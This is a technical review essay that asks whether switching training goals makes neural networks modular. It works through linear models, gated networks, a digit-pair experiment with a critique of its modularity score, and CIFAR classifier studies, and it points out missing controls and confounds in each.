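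The fixed-goal comparison therefore changes both whether the goal switches and how much data the network sees, since the fixed-goal network sees one set of pairs and the MVG network sees two. A fixed goal that contained both sets would produce the same modular matrix. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that each goal supplies only part of the information. They also list as a limitation that their model can satisfy all its goals simultaneously, which they say non-linear systems cannot do. But this depends on whether the goals contradict each other, and linear networks can face contradictory goals too. Without a goal cue, no network can satisfy both AND and OR, which require different outputs for one-sided images. And if training covers all 256 possible retina images, each goal specifies the right answer for every input. Switching then supplies no missing examples, so the explanation for the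 modular matrix does not apply to the retina task.

When two goals are chosen at random and have more than two inputs, usually no matrix satisfies both. In the paper's simulations of this case, the weights moved around the region where the two sets of solutions come closest, and did poorly on both goals. The authors call this evolutionary confusion.

### What the speedup measures

The model also offers an explanation for the finding that evolution reaches its goal faster under MVG. In the two-by-two example, it is easiest to follow the sum s = a₁₁ + a₁₂ and the difference d = a₁₁ − a₁₂. With the connection cost restored and r set to 1, the first goal gives

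ds/dt = 4 − (4 + 2ε)s

dd/dt = −2εd

The sum quickly approaches 1, which satisfies the goal. The difference then shrinks towards 0 at the rate 2ε, because (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest sum of squares of all pairs of weights that add up to 1. If ε is 0.001, the difference changes about 2,000 times more slowly than the sum. Under the second goal, the difference quickly approaches 1 and the sum slowly shrinks towards 0. When the goals alternate, each goal quickly sets the quantity that the other barely changes, so the time the weights take to reach the identity hardly depends on ε.

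The same happens in larger matrices. A goal with k independent pairs leaves N − k slow directions for each output, and a second goal with enough new inputs removes them. Kashtan and colleagues define the speedup as the convergence time under a fixed goal divided by the convergence time under MVG. This ratio grows in proportion to 1/ε.

This definition compares the times taken to reach different solutions. Most of the fixed-goal time is spent moving slowly towards the solution with the lowest penalty, after the network has already learned to give the right outputs. In the earlier simulations of logic circuits, the time to be explained was the time needed to find any perfect solution. The paper treats the slow phase as an analogue of the plateaus on which such simulations get stuck. The analogy is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect that a network trained by gradient descent will reach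 a low loss sooner when its goal keeps switching.

The connection cost also determines what happens when switching stops. In a three-by-three example, the modular matrix has a cost of 5ε, compared with 3.7ε for the best matrix for one of the goals alone. If that goal becomes permanent, the weights drift towards the single-goal matrix and modularity decays over a time of about 1/ε, much as the 2005 circuits lost their modules. Without weight decay, the weights would not drift, because the modular matrix has no error on the remaining goal and so there is no gradient to change it.

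### Goals that almost agree

In one variant of the model, no matrix satisfies both goals, so the weights have to change at every switch, as they did in 2005. Kashtan and colleagues used two goals in three dimensions whose modular solutions differ in a single entry, 1 for one goal and 1.1 for the other. They report that the system quickly became modular and then moved back and forth between two similar modular matrices. The adaptation was nearly complete only if the switching interval was long enough for the weights to move from one matrix to the other but much shorter than 1/ε.

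However, if the connection cost is negligible and training converges before each switch, a calculation with the paper's numbers shows that the first row of the matrix settles into a cycle between roughly (1.04, −0.02, 0.01) and (1.06, −0.01, −0.02), where the two sets of solutions are closest. The modular solutions are (1, 0, 0) and (1.1, 0, 0). The cycle is nearly modular because the unwanted weights are small, but a typical switch changes them as much as it changes the main weight. Gradient descent has minimised how far the weights move at each switch, but it has not confined the change to one module.

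The paper concludes from this variant that modular structure "is selected for the ability to adapt rapidly when the goal switches", but its equations contain no selection for fast adaptation. The weights stay near the modular matrices because the goals are nearly consistent and the function that nearly satisfies both is modular.

### Adding a hidden layer

A single matrix with no hidden neurons can compute a given function in only one way, but a network with a hidden layer can compute it in many, so learning a modular function no longer guarantees modular wiring. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, also from Alon's laboratory, studied networks in which the product of two matrices, A and B, must equal a target matrix G. If G is the identity, any invertible A works, as long as B is its inverse. Modular pairs make up a vanishingly small fraction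 of these solutions, and simulations with additive mutations found non-modular solutions.

For example, with the two-by-two goals, one hidden neuron can compute the sum of the inputs and another their difference, and the next layer can recover both inputs from those two values. As in the earlier example with squares, both neurons read both inputs but the output has no error, so further switching cannot separate them.

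Plain gradient descent also should not separate them, for a general reason. Suppose both layers start with Gaussian random weights of equal variance within each layer. If we rotate the hidden layer, so that each neuron becomes a mixture of the old ones, and adjust the next layer to match, the outputs and the loss stay the same. The rotated starting point is as likely as the original, and gradient descent takes the two to endpoints that differ by the same rotation. Training therefore has no tendency to line up subgoals with individual hidden neurons, whatever the goals and however often they switch. Weight decay does not change this, because rotation preserves the sum of the squared weights. Modules made of particular neurons need something that distinguishes a single neuron from a mixture, such as a threshold or a constraint that keeps weights from going negative.

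### Weights with fast gates

Sandbrink and colleagues added ingredients of this kind. Their network consists of several parallel paths, each with its own weight matrix W_p and a single number c_p, called its gate, that multiplies the path's output:

y = Σₚ cₚ Wₚ x

Each task has its own teacher, a fixed random matrix that gives the correct output. The tasks alternate in blocks, so the block length is the switching interval. The network receives no cue about which task is current or when it changes. The main experiment used two paths, two teachers, 20 inputs and 10 outputs, and training lasted 20 blocks, with ten random starts. The teachers were orthogonal (corresponding rows were perpendicular), so the tasks required different outputs for the same input and no single matrix could satisfy both. In this respect the tasks resemble AND and OR more than the goals of the 2009 model do.

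Gradient descent trains the weights and the gates together, on the loss

L = ½⟨‖y* − y‖²⟩ + ½λ₁(‖c‖ − 1)² + λ₂ Σₚ max(0, −cₚ)

Here y* is the correct output, and the angle brackets denote an average over examples. The second term keeps the total size of the gates close to 1, and the third discourages negative gates. The gates also had a learning rate about 43 times that of the weights. Their time constant, the inverse of the learning rate, was 0.03, compared with 1.3 for the weights.

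These constraints allow specialised paths without requiring them. The network could also hold both gates at ½ and retrain both matrices on the new task after every switch, and early in training it did roughly this. Both matrices moved towards whichever teacher was active, overwriting what they had learned in the previous block, and the loss became low only towards the end of each block. Sandbrink and colleagues call this the forgetful regime. After several switches, each matrix settled near a different teacher. From then on, the network responded to a switch mainly by closing one gate and opening the other, and the loss fell quickly. They call this the flexible regime. A comparison network with no penalties on the gates and no difference in learning rates stayed in the forgetful regime.

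### How the paths specialise

The calculation behind this result reduces each path to a pair of numbers w_p, which give the amount of each teacher that its matrix contains. If e is the error y* − y in the same two coordinates, the equations become

τ_w · dwₚ/dt = cₚ e

τ_c · dcₚ/dt = wₚ · e − (slope of the gate penalties)

A path's weights learn faster the more open its gate is. The gate opens when the path's output points in the direction of the error, and closes when the output points the other way.

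Suppose the network has learned task 1 and the task switches, so that e = (−1, 1). If the paths have specialised completely, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), the products w·e are −1 and +1, so the first gate closes and the second opens at full speed. If the paths are only slightly different, say (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the products are −0.2 and +0.2, and the gates move a fifth as fast. If the paths are identical, the task error cannot separate the gates, and the network has to adapt by changing its weights. A small difference between the paths therefore grows, because it makes the gates differ, which makes the paths learn different things.

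Fast gates also protect what the paths have learned. While the gates are changing over, the old path is still partly open and begins to learn the new task. For a network that starts a block fully specialised, Sandbrink and colleagues derived

w̄ = √( 1 − (τ_c / 2τ_w)(1 − c̄²) )

where w̄ measures how different the two paths are and c̄ is the difference between their gates. During a switch, c̄ goes from 1 through 0 to −1, and w̄ is lowest in the middle. With the time constants of the main experiment it drops only to about 0.994, but with equal time constants it would drop to about 0.71. The formula leaves out any movement that the two paths make together towards the current teacher. *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same division of labour in deeper networks: each task quickly acquires its own gains, most of them near zero, and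 these shield the slower weights from tasks to which they contribute little.

### Longer blocks help

Each block nearly undoes the work of the one before, but only when the blocks are very short. The first-order changes in the difference between the paths cancel when the task switches back, because the error has the opposite sign. The feedback between weights and gates also produces a second-order change. The error enters this change twice, so its sign does not matter and the change adds up from block to block. This change is proportional to the square of the block length, so if the total training time is fixed, doubling the block length halves the number of blocks but quadruples the gain from each, and the paths specialise twice as much.

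This derivation holds early in training, for blocks much shorter than the gates' time constant. In simulations with total training time held constant, specialisation also increased with block length. Very fast switching works well in the 2009 model because averaging two goals that agree does no harm. But when the tasks contradict each other, the network has to stay on one task long enough for the gates to respond.

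The block-length experiment is also the paper's best evidence that the schedule matters. The main comparison was between constrained and unconstrained networks trained on the same alternating tasks. It shows the effect of the constraints, but it can't show how much modularity switching adds because it included no network trained on a fixed goal.

### Tasks with shared parts

In the main experiment, the two tasks had nothing in common, so the experiment did not use modularly varying goals. The network formed one module for each whole task rather than one for each shared subgoal, as in the 2005 experiments.

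Of all the results in the two papers, an additional experiment by Sandbrink and colleagues comes closest to a gradient-descent version of MVG with conflicting goals. They took three teachers, A, B and C, and trained a network with three paths on the sums A + B, A + C and B + C, so that any two tasks shared a teacher. The paths specialised in the individual teachers, even though the network never received one alone as a task, and the gates combined the paths in pairs. Giving each sum its own path would also have satisfied all the constraints on the gates.

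Even so, much of the solution was built into the architecture. The network had three separate paths before training began, and it could compute a weighted sum of three matrices, which was the form of the correct solution. Each path connected all the inputs to all the outputs, before and after training. The modularity that emerged was functional rather than structural, and Sandbrink and colleagues measured it by comparing the paths with the teachers.

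The number of paths also matters. With four paths and two teachers, the network spread each task over several paths, and the surplus paths became inactive only with a penalty on the weights. With fewer paths than tasks, it could not store a separate solution for each task. In *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, an undivided network had much more interference than one with built-in modules, especially when the tasks were similar and the initial weights were small.

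### Removing the paths and the constraints

Sandbrink and colleagues therefore tried an ordinary two-layer linear network with no separate paths and 20 hidden neurons, just enough to store both teachers. They applied the gate penalties to every weight in the second layer and let that layer learn six times as fast as the first. The hidden neurons divided into two groups, one for each teacher, and the second layer switched between them. Each output had one strong connection, which moved to a different hidden neuron when the task changed. Without the penalties, each output kept several strong connections that did not depend on the task.

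This is stronger evidence than the gated network provides, because training had to create the groups. But by the rotation argument above, only the penalty on negative weights lines the groups up with individual neurons. The bound on the second layer in this experiment applied to the square root of its summed squared weights, which rotation does not change, and the higher learning rate applied to the whole layer, so it did not distinguish between neurons either.

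The paper describes the faster learning rate and the penalties as necessary and sufficient for this behaviour. Its simulations support this for the settings searched, where specialisation depended on the speed of the second layer, the strength of the penalties and the block length. In the gated network, however, the gates do not always need a higher learning rate. A gate's slope adds up contributions from the whole matrix it scales, while each part of the matrix receives only its own contribution, so gates move faster even at the same learning rate when the task has many dimensions. The settings listed for a test with increasingly similar teachers give gates and weights the same time constant and omit the penalty on negative gates. In a single run of this test, specialisation still appeared and faded gradually as the teachers became more alike.

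### New combinations and non-linear networks

If the modules are useful, they should help with combinations the network has not been trained on. To test this, Sandbrink and colleagues reversed the order of the experiment with sums. They first trained three paths on A, B and C separately and then switched to A + B, A + C and B + C. The flexible network learned the sums much faster than the forgetful one. For each sum, it closed the unneeded gate and opened the other two equally, and its paths stayed specialised.

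In a harder version, each new task took some of its outputs from one teacher and the rest from another. The flexible network again adapted quickly, but only after the experimenters gave every output of every path its own gate. A path with a single gate cannot contribute only some of its outputs, so the design of the gates determined which recombinations were possible.

The non-linear test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. One task was to name the digit. The other relabelled the even digits 0 to 4 and the odd digits 5 to 9, which changed the labels of eight digits. The network again had no cue. The researchers first trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, to about 90% accuracy on ordinary MNIST. They then attached two gated paths to its last hidden layer and alternated the tasks for ten blocks. After the first few switches, the flexible version recovered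 its accuracy quickly each time, while the forgetful one had to keep relearning. Two relabellings of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, gave comparable switching speeds, although one was closer to the original labels than the other.

The digit tasks share a subgoal, since both require the network to recognise the digit before labelling it. But the convolutional network had learned to recognise digits before the switching began, and the two labellings already had separate paths. The test shows that fast gates can select between two learned mappings in a non-linear network, but it could not show whether switching goals would have separated recognition from labelling in a network trained from scratch.

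## Direct attempts: the retina task and pairs of digits

Nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment, which is to use backpropagation to train one network on Kashtan and Alon's alternating retina goals and another on AND alone, then compare their Qm. Computing time can't be the reason, because a laptop could train hundreds of these networks in an afternoon. A fully connected network of the original shape has 42 weights and 7 thresholds, and there are only 256 possible images. Someone may well have tried the experiment without writing it up, so the lack of published results isn't evidence for or against the idea that switching goals makes these networks modular.

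### Near misses on the retina

Most work on the retina task has used evolution. Clune and colleagues evolved their networks, as does a public implementation, pkg.go.dev's *retina* (2021), a package for the Go programming language. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) also used evolution. When its algorithm rewarded a high Q as well as good performance, only 22% of the winning networks divided the task in the way the researchers had recommended. When it rewarded that division, 92% did. A retina network can therefore score well on Q without having the expected modules, so Q alone does not show that a network has them.

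*Neural Sculpting* (2023) comes closer in its training method, but each network learned a single fixed function. It trained ordinary multilayer networks on the complete truth tables of functions built from AND and OR, then pruned them to uncover the structure of the task.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, used gradient descent to train a network on a different task with a fixed goal. The network had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and four outputs. Each output was a random non-linear function of one input, so four separate channels would have solved the task. Without noise in the neurons, training found solutions whose connections did not fall into four groups. Qian and colleagues point out that many more solutions mix the inputs in the early layers and unmix them later than keep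 them separate.

That task is easier to divide than the retina task, because the network doesn't have to combine the parts at the end. A retina network trained on AND alone would therefore probably not be modular either, so switching goals could still make it much more modular.

### Modular solutions and broad minima

The AI Safety Camp group, whose attempt to replicate the evolutionary experiments had failed, ran some retina experiments on a related question. They suspected that modular solutions lie in broader minima, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from the solution. Gradient descent is probably more likely to find a broad minimum than a narrow one, so it might favour modular networks even though it does not select for fast adaptation.

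In 2022 the group wrote that this idea seemed to hold up in experiments with simple networks on the retina problem, and invited others to repeat them. They gave no figures for how many networks they compared or how modular or broad the solutions were. *Selection Theorems*, the index of the project's posts, lists five titles, none of which refers to results for the retina task or RMVG.

The group did publish some theory. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, start from a network that has reached perfect loss. Close to that point, the curvature of the loss determines how broad the minimum is. For a network with a single output f, the curvature for a pair of weights is

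Hⱼₖ = ℓ″ · Σₓ (∂f/∂wⱼ)(∂f/∂wₖ)

where the sum runs over the training inputs and ℓ″ is the curvature of the loss as a function of the output. Each derivative ∂f/∂wⱼ is itself a function of the input, and McDougall and colleagues treat it as a feature of the network. In the network f = w₀ + w₁x + w₂cos(x), for example, the features are 1, x and cos(x). If two features were identical on all the training data, the network could raise one weight and lower the other without changing its output, and the minimum would be flat in that direction. A solution with fewer independent features, or with smaller ones, is therefore broader.

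This doesn't by itself favour modules. Rotating a linear hidden layer changes neither the loss nor the curvatures, so a solution that mixes the two halves of the input can be exactly as broad as one that separates them. Any advantage for modular solutions has to come from the non-linear neurons, and the retina numbers that would have been the evidence for it are unpublished.

Even if modular solutions are broader, a network trained on AND alone would benefit from this too, so both scores would rise and switching goals would still not be effective. The theory also assumes perfect loss, which a network cannot reach on both AND and OR without a cue for the current goal.

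### Goals that rarely repeat

Under RMVG, the goals share subgoals but rarely or never repeat, so a network cannot become tuned to one particular switch between goals. A network with a module for each subgoal could still reuse its modules for each new goal. The AI Safety Camp group also thought training might fail to converge.

The retina is a poor source of such goals. Two yes-or-no subgoals can be combined in only 16 ways, and six of those ignore at least one of the objects, which leaves ten. The group therefore suggested pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. A convolutional network would see two digits, x and y, and learn to output

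ax + by

The experimenter would change a and b after a fixed number of epochs, and the network could learn about them only through its errors. The group wanted to know whether networks trained this way would be more modular than networks trained with a and b fixed.

There is a problem with this set of goals. Suppose that the last hidden layer has two neurons. In the intended solution, one outputs x and the other outputs y, and only the two output weights have to change when the goal does. But we can also write

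ax + by = ½(a + b)(x + y) + ½(a − b)(x − y)

so a network whose two neurons output x + y and x − y can also follow every change of goal by changing two output weights. If we divide both neurons' outputs by √2, the mixed pair is a rotation of the intended pair, and gradient descent relearns the output weights at exactly the same speed.

Drawing new values of a and b favors keeping both digits available. A network that only ever adds them can treat 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 as the same case, but one that has to learn 2x − 7y next must distinguish them. At this layer, however, the changing goals don't favor keeping the two digits in separate neurons. RMVG prevents the network from being tuned to a single switch between goals, but a mixed network that suits the whole set of goals can adapt to the next one as well as a modular network can.

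### The one digit-pair run

One reader tried the experiment and posted the results in a reply to the proposal. The reader joined two MNIST digits, x and y, side by side in one image and trained networks whose second-to-last layer had two nodes. Some networks learned the fixed sum x + y for 100 epochs. The others learned ax + by, with a and b drawn at random from the non-zero integers between −8 and 8 and redrawn every 10 epochs. For the last 10 epochs, a and b were both 1, so all the networks finished on the same goal.

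To measure modularity, the commenter kept one digit fixed, replaced the other with a random one and compared the network's activations (the outputs of its neurons) before and after. If v and w are the two lists of activations, the score is

|v − w| / √( |v| |w| )

In a network with a separate part for each digit, replacing the right digit should leave the activations in the left part unchanged. A lower score was therefore supposed to mean more modularity.

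The average was 0.68 ± 0.02 for the fixed sum and 0.55 ± 0.05 for varying goals, with about four random seeds each. The 0.55 excludes one or two runs with varying goals in which the network failed to learn anything. The commenter concluded that varying the goals has some effect, but was not satisfied with the measure.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations across four runs, the difference of 0.13 is about five times its standard error. Leaving out the failed runs could have biased the average, but a more serious concern is that the score may not measure modularity at all.

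### Why the score can fall without modules

Suppose that the activations are the sum of three lists, c + l + r. The list c is the same for every image, l depends only on the left digit and r only on the right one. Every neuron may receive a share of all three, so the network can be as tangled as we like. Let C be the squared length of c, and let V be the average squared length of l and also of r. If l and r average to zero and vary independently, replacing the right digit changes the activations by an average squared distance of 2V, while their own average squared length is C + 2V. The score is then roughly

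√( 2V / (C + 2V) )

With C = 2.33 and V = 1, the score is 0.68. If V falls to 0.5, so that all the neurons respond less strongly to both digits, the score drops to 0.55. Doubling C instead has the same effect. Either change reproduces the commenter's result without separating anything.

Something like this could easily happen when the goals vary. If all digits are equally common, the average correct answer is 4.5(a + b), which usually changes at a switch. A network can follow that average by using neurons that respond similarly to every image, and such neurons add to C. We can't tell from the commenter's results whether this happened. A network that completely ignored its input would score 0, the best possible value.

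The score also fails to detect separation when it is present. For example, one layer might have a neuron that outputs L, a number that depends on the left digit, and another that outputs R, which depends on the right digit. In a second layer, the two neurons output (L + R)/√2 and (L − R)/√2. If a new right digit raises R by 4, the first layer's activations change by (0, 4) and the second's by about (2.83, −2.83). Both changes have length 4, and the two layers' activation vectors also match in length before and after the change. The two layers therefore always get the same score, although only the first is modular. The same is true for any rotation, because the score depends only on lengths and distances.

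Perfect separation also has no fixed score. The pixels of the joined image are perfectly separated, since half belong to each digit. If all digit images have the same Euclidean norm as vectors of pixel values, the pixels score √(1 − q), where q is the cosine similarity of the old and new digits (1 for identical images, 0 for images that share no ink). For q = 0.4, the score is 0.77, which would make the raw image look less modular than either kind of trained network.

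### The schedule and the size of the switches

The run met the definition of RMVG. Each network with varying goals received nine pairs of coefficients, drawn at random from 256 possible pairs, before the final sum. The chance that any of the nine repeated was only about 13%. But nine switches are far fewer than in the 2005 experiments.

Switching faster would raise the number, but these coefficients make very fast switching useless. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so a and b both average to zero. For an image with digits x and y, the squared error of an output f, averaged over all the goals, is

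f² + 25.5(x² + y²)

where 25.5 is the average of a². The network can reduce only the first term, and the best it can do is to output 0 for every image. It then has no reason to recognise the digits at all. Drawing a and b from 1 to 8 would avoid this, but the average goal would be 4.5(x + y), which is just the fixed sum on a larger scale. In the fast limit, neither choice rewards the network for telling the two digits apart.

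Varying the coefficients also makes the errors much larger. If all digits are equally common, the correct answers for the fixed sum have a typical size (root mean square) of about 10. At a switch between two random pairs of coefficients, the correct answer for an image typically changes by about 54. With squared error, the gradient grows in proportion to the error, so a network that had learned the old goal well would get far larger gradients at a switch than a network learning the fixed sum ever does. That might explain why some runs failed, although an optimiser that rescales its steps, such as Adam, which the proposal mentioned, would reduce the effect. The two groups of networks therefore differed in the size of their errors as well as in whether their goals shared subgoals.

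The two-node layer limits the conclusions in another way. The earlier layers can reach the output only through two numbers, so the commenter had built in a narrow interface between recognising the digits and combining them. The fixed-sum networks had the same interface, so it can't explain the difference in scores by itself. But if a network kept recognition separate from the final arithmetic, we could not attribute that separation to the changing goals.

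### Missing controls

An untrained network with the same architecture would show how much the score depends on the images and the random starting weights. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether training on the fixed sum raised the score or training on varying goals lowered it. The commenter also didn't report the networks' accuracy. The networks trained on the fixed sum had 100 epochs on the final goal, while those trained on varying goals had only 10. Training a network on the fixed sum for 10 epochs would help separate the effect of the earlier goals from the effect of less training on the final one.

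To find out whether the digits have separate modules, an experimenter could silence (lesion) one unit at a time and see which digit's contribution to the sum is disrupted. Silencing a unit in a left-digit module should cause errors in the left digit's contribution but not the right's. A simpler test could have used the recorded activations to compare how much each neuron's activation changes when the left digit changes and when the right digit does. Counting connections would not be enough, because Béna and Goodman (2021) found that structural modularity in artificial neural networks does not in general guarantee functional specialisation.

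The experiment also needs a control in which the goal varies without shared subgoals. The target could be a random function of all the pixels in the joined image, redrawn at each switch. Giving each pair of digits a new random number every 10 epochs would not work, because the network would still have to recognise both digits. A second control would keep the digits but vary only the scale, by training the network on k(x + y) with a new k every 10 epochs. The switches would still produce large errors and change the average answer, but the network would never have to tell the two digits apart. If its score also fell to about 0.55, the drop would not be due to recombining subgoals.

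## Image classifiers whose target class keeps switching

In 2020 Lu Chen and Masayuki Murata published two larger experiments, one in a conference paper, *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals*, and the other in a longer journal paper, *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting*. In both, they trained convolutional networks on photographs while repeatedly switching the goal, then looked for modules. They hoped to remedy catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill while a network learns a new one. They took the idea of switching goals from Kashtan and Alon and thanked Kashtan in both papers for his source code, but they trained their networks with backpropagation.

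### One class against the rest

The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class. Each goal was to decide whether an image belonged to one particular class. Chen and Murata switched goals, for example from "airplane or not" to "truck or not", by changing the labels and keeping the same images. The network had two outputs, yes and no, and received no input indicating the current goal.

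Switching the target class is not strictly MVG, because "airplane" and "truck" are single classes with no parts to recombine, whereas L AND R and L OR R combine the same two parts in different ways. The conference paper states that the goals "do not share clear subproblems" and gives the method a different name. Chen and Murata argue that photographs share edges, intersecting lines and curves, so real tasks fall somewhere between goals with identical subgoals and goals with none. This is reasonable, but it means nobody can list the subgoals in advance and look for them in the trained network. Neither paper includes the control this argument needs, in which a random tenth of the images is labeled "yes" at each switch.

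The goals contradict each other, as the retina goals do. Airplanes and trucks make up a fifth of the images, and a network with fixed weights gets each of these right under only one of the two goals. Even if it gets every other image right, its average accuracy over the two goals is at most 80% + 10% = 90%. A network that answers "no" to every image also gets 90%. The limit is the same with more target classes.

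So a network that scores above 90% on each goal just after training on it must be changing its weights at every switch. Only accuracies above 90% are informative, because a network that always answers "no" scores 90%. An accuracy of 96.5%, for example, means 1,750 wrong answers instead of 5,000.

To discourage that answer, Chen and Murata weighted the training examples so that the few "yes" images counted as much as the many "no" images. With these weights, a network trained with very fast switching would give both airplanes and trucks a 90% probability of "yes", which again is right for 90% of the images under either goal. But their shortest switching interval was one epoch, or about 1,560 training steps in the journal paper, so the network had time to learn each goal instead of averaging the two.

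### How the journal paper trained and scored its networks

The network had four convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. Each convolutional layer consists of channels, and each channel detects one kind of visual pattern at every position in the image. A small grid of nine weights, called a filter, connects a channel to a channel in the next layer. Chen and Murata repeated the following cycle for 600 epochs:

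1. Train on the current goal for one epoch.
2. Multiply every filter weight by 0.99.
3. Switch to the other goal.

The multiplication is a form of connection cost. A weight that training didn't otherwise change would shrink to 0.99⁶⁰⁰ of its starting value, or about 0.2%. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change Q, so the multiplication can affect Q only if training restores some weights while others fade.

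To calculate Q, Chen and Murata turned the convolutional layers into a graph with channels as nodes and filters as connections. The strength of the connection between channels i and j is

Aᵢⱼ = (nᵢ + nⱼ) · vᵢⱼ

where vᵢⱼ is the variance of the filter's nine weights, and nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of channels in the two layers. The factor in brackets compensates for the fact that filters between larger layers start with smaller random weights. The graph has 195 nodes and 7,264 connections. A fast search procedure called the Louvain method then looks for the division with the highest Q. The scores are plain Q, not Qm, so we can't compare them with the 0.15 and 0.35 from the retina task.

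The graph leaves out the fully connected layers, which contain about 95% of the network's weights. If the last hidden layer distinguished airplanes from trucks, the network could switch goals by changing only the 1,024 weights between that layer's 512 neurons and the two outputs. None of those weights are in the graph. Q therefore measures whether the detectors of visual patterns form groups, but not whether the network keeps recognition separate from the choice of target class.

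### The airplane and truck scores

| Training | Learning rate | Q |
|---|---|---|
| None (average of ten networks) | – | 0.1424 |
| Airplane only | 0.07 | 0.1865 |
| Truck for 100 epochs, then airplane for 600 | not stated | 0.1933 |
| Airplane only, with shrinkage | not stated | 0.1995 |
| Airplane and truck in turn, with shrinkage | 0.1 | 0.2041 |
| Airplane only | 0.01 | 0.2339 |
| Airplane only, with shrinkage | 0.01 | 0.2694 |

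Most of the rise in Q above the untrained score occurred without switching. Training with both switching and shrinkage raised Q from 0.1865 to 0.2041, a gain of 0.0176. Training on airplanes alone, with shrinkage but no switching, raised it to 0.1995, a gain of 0.0130, or about three quarters of the total. Switching accounts for the remaining 0.0046.

Chen and Murata conclude that restricting the connections cannot explain the whole result, because the network with switching scored higher. For Q, this conclusion rests on a difference of 0.0046 between two single runs. The only repeats in the paper are the ten untrained networks, which varied by ±0.0018, and trained networks may vary more. In an appendix, a network that learned truck first and then airplane scored 0.1933. Chen and Murata describe this as close to the ordinary fixed-goal score, but it is 0.0068 higher, which is more than the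 0.0046 difference behind their conclusion.

The design also does not include a network trained with switching but no shrinkage. Subtracting one gain from the other assumes that the two effects add up. If shrinkage matters more when the goal keeps changing, the estimate of one quarter for switching is meaningless.

Two other pairs of goals gave larger gains. With bird and dog, Q was 0.1856 for the fixed goal and 0.2203 for switching plus shrinkage. With vehicles and household furniture, two of the 20 broad classes in the related dataset CIFAR-100, the scores were 0.1982 and 0.2193. Q was higher with switching plus shrinkage for all three pairs, so the combined effect is less likely to be due to chance.

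But the paper reports no Q for shrinkage alone with either of these pairs, and the effect of shrinkage varies too much for us to use a figure from another experiment. In a later experiment at a learning rate of 0.01, shrinking every filter raised Q by 0.0355 with airplane as the fixed goal, but by only 0.0007 with dog. Subtracting the first figure from the bird and dog gain of 0.0347 would leave nothing to attribute to switching, while subtracting the second would leave nearly all of the gain.

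### The learning rate matters more than switching

The switching network trained at a learning rate of 0.1, and the fixed-goal network at 0.07 because its gradients exploded at 0.1. In the second half of the journal paper, Chen and Murata judged these rates too high for learning a single goal and changed to 0.01. An ordinary fixed-goal network then scored 0.2339 with airplane and 0.2336 with dog, both higher than the scores of all three switching networks above. On CIFAR-100, the fixed-goal score at 0.01 was 0.2563.

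Lowering the learning rate from 0.07 to 0.01 raised Q by 0.0474 for the airplane class. That increase is 2.7 times the combined gain from switching and shrinkage, and about ten times the part of that gain left for switching after accounting for shrinkage.

The unequal learning rates did not necessarily produce the gain. If Q rises steadily as the learning rate falls, the fixed-goal network's lower rate gave it an advantage in the main comparison, and equal rates would have shown a larger effect of switching. However, the only evidence for that trend is one network at each of two rates, and the trend may not extend to 0.1, where fixed-goal training breaks down. Chen and Murata report no switching network at 0.01, the rate that suits the fixed goal, so we don't know whether switching would raise Q there. The published numbers suggest that lowering the learning rate raises Q more than switching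 goals does.

### From two goals to eight

Chen and Murata also trained networks on randomly chosen sets of two, four, six and eight classes. Every set included airplane and left out cat and ship, which they saved to test later as new goals. As the number of goals increased, Q tended to rise and accuracy fell. Q was lowest with a single goal. The scores appear only in a plot.

The comparison between networks with two goals and those with eight is better evidence for an effect of changing goals than the airplane and truck comparison. All of these networks had the shrinkage, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. The comparison also used several sets of classes, so the result is less likely to come from one lucky run.

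Still, adding goals gives the network more to learn as well as more variety in its switches. To tell airplanes from everything else, a network can ignore the difference between a frog and a horse. Once frog and horse are both goals, it needs patterns that separate them. In the linear model of Kashtan and colleagues, the second goal had its effect because it supplied information, and training on both goals at once worked as well as switching between them. The same could be true here. Training an ordinary classifier to name all eight classes at once, with the same shrinkage, would test this. If its Q were equally high, the rise would come from the number of classes and not from switching between them.

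### Faster learning of new classes

Kashtan and Alon expected modular networks to adapt quickly, so Chen and Murata trained the same networks for another 50 epochs on a new goal, either cat or ship. The network that had switched between airplane and truck learned both new goals faster than the one trained only on airplane. The difference was larger for cat. Chen and Murata suggest that ships resemble airplanes enough for the airplane-only network to learn them quickly too.

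However, networks that had alternated between airplane and deer, dog or horse learned ship more slowly than the fixed-goal network did. Networks that had switched among more goals learned both new classes faster.

In the appendices, repeating the cat test with a fixed-goal network at a learning rate of 0.1 made no large difference, so the gap between 0.07 and 0.1 probably does not explain the result. The network that learned truck and then airplane did about as well on cat as the ordinary fixed-goal network, so one earlier switch was not enough to give an advantage. Networks learned more slowly with shrinkage alone than with switching and shrinkage together, so switching seems to have affected learning speed more than it affected Q.

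To connect this speed with modularity, Chen and Murata compared the filter weights before and after a network learned the new class. The fixed-goal network changed little, as its old and new weights were highly correlated. The switching network changed more, and its connections between modules changed more than those within modules. Chen and Murata regard stable modules with flexible connections between them as the key to fast learning.

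There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. If the weights have a standard deviation of σ, and learning adds unrelated changes with a standard deviation of δ, the correlation between old and new weights is

σ / √(σ² + δ²)

When δ is half of σ, the correlation is 0.89. If shrinkage has already halved the weights, the same changes give a correlation of 0.71. A network with smaller weights therefore looks more flexible even if learning changes it by the same amount. On this measure, the network with shrinkage alone changed more than the switching network.

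The same arithmetic applies to modules. The Louvain method groups strongly connected channels, so the filters inside a module tend to have larger weights, and changes of equal size affect their correlation less. This can't be the full explanation, because the order was reversed in one of the later networks, but it means the correlations alone can't show that the modules were stable.

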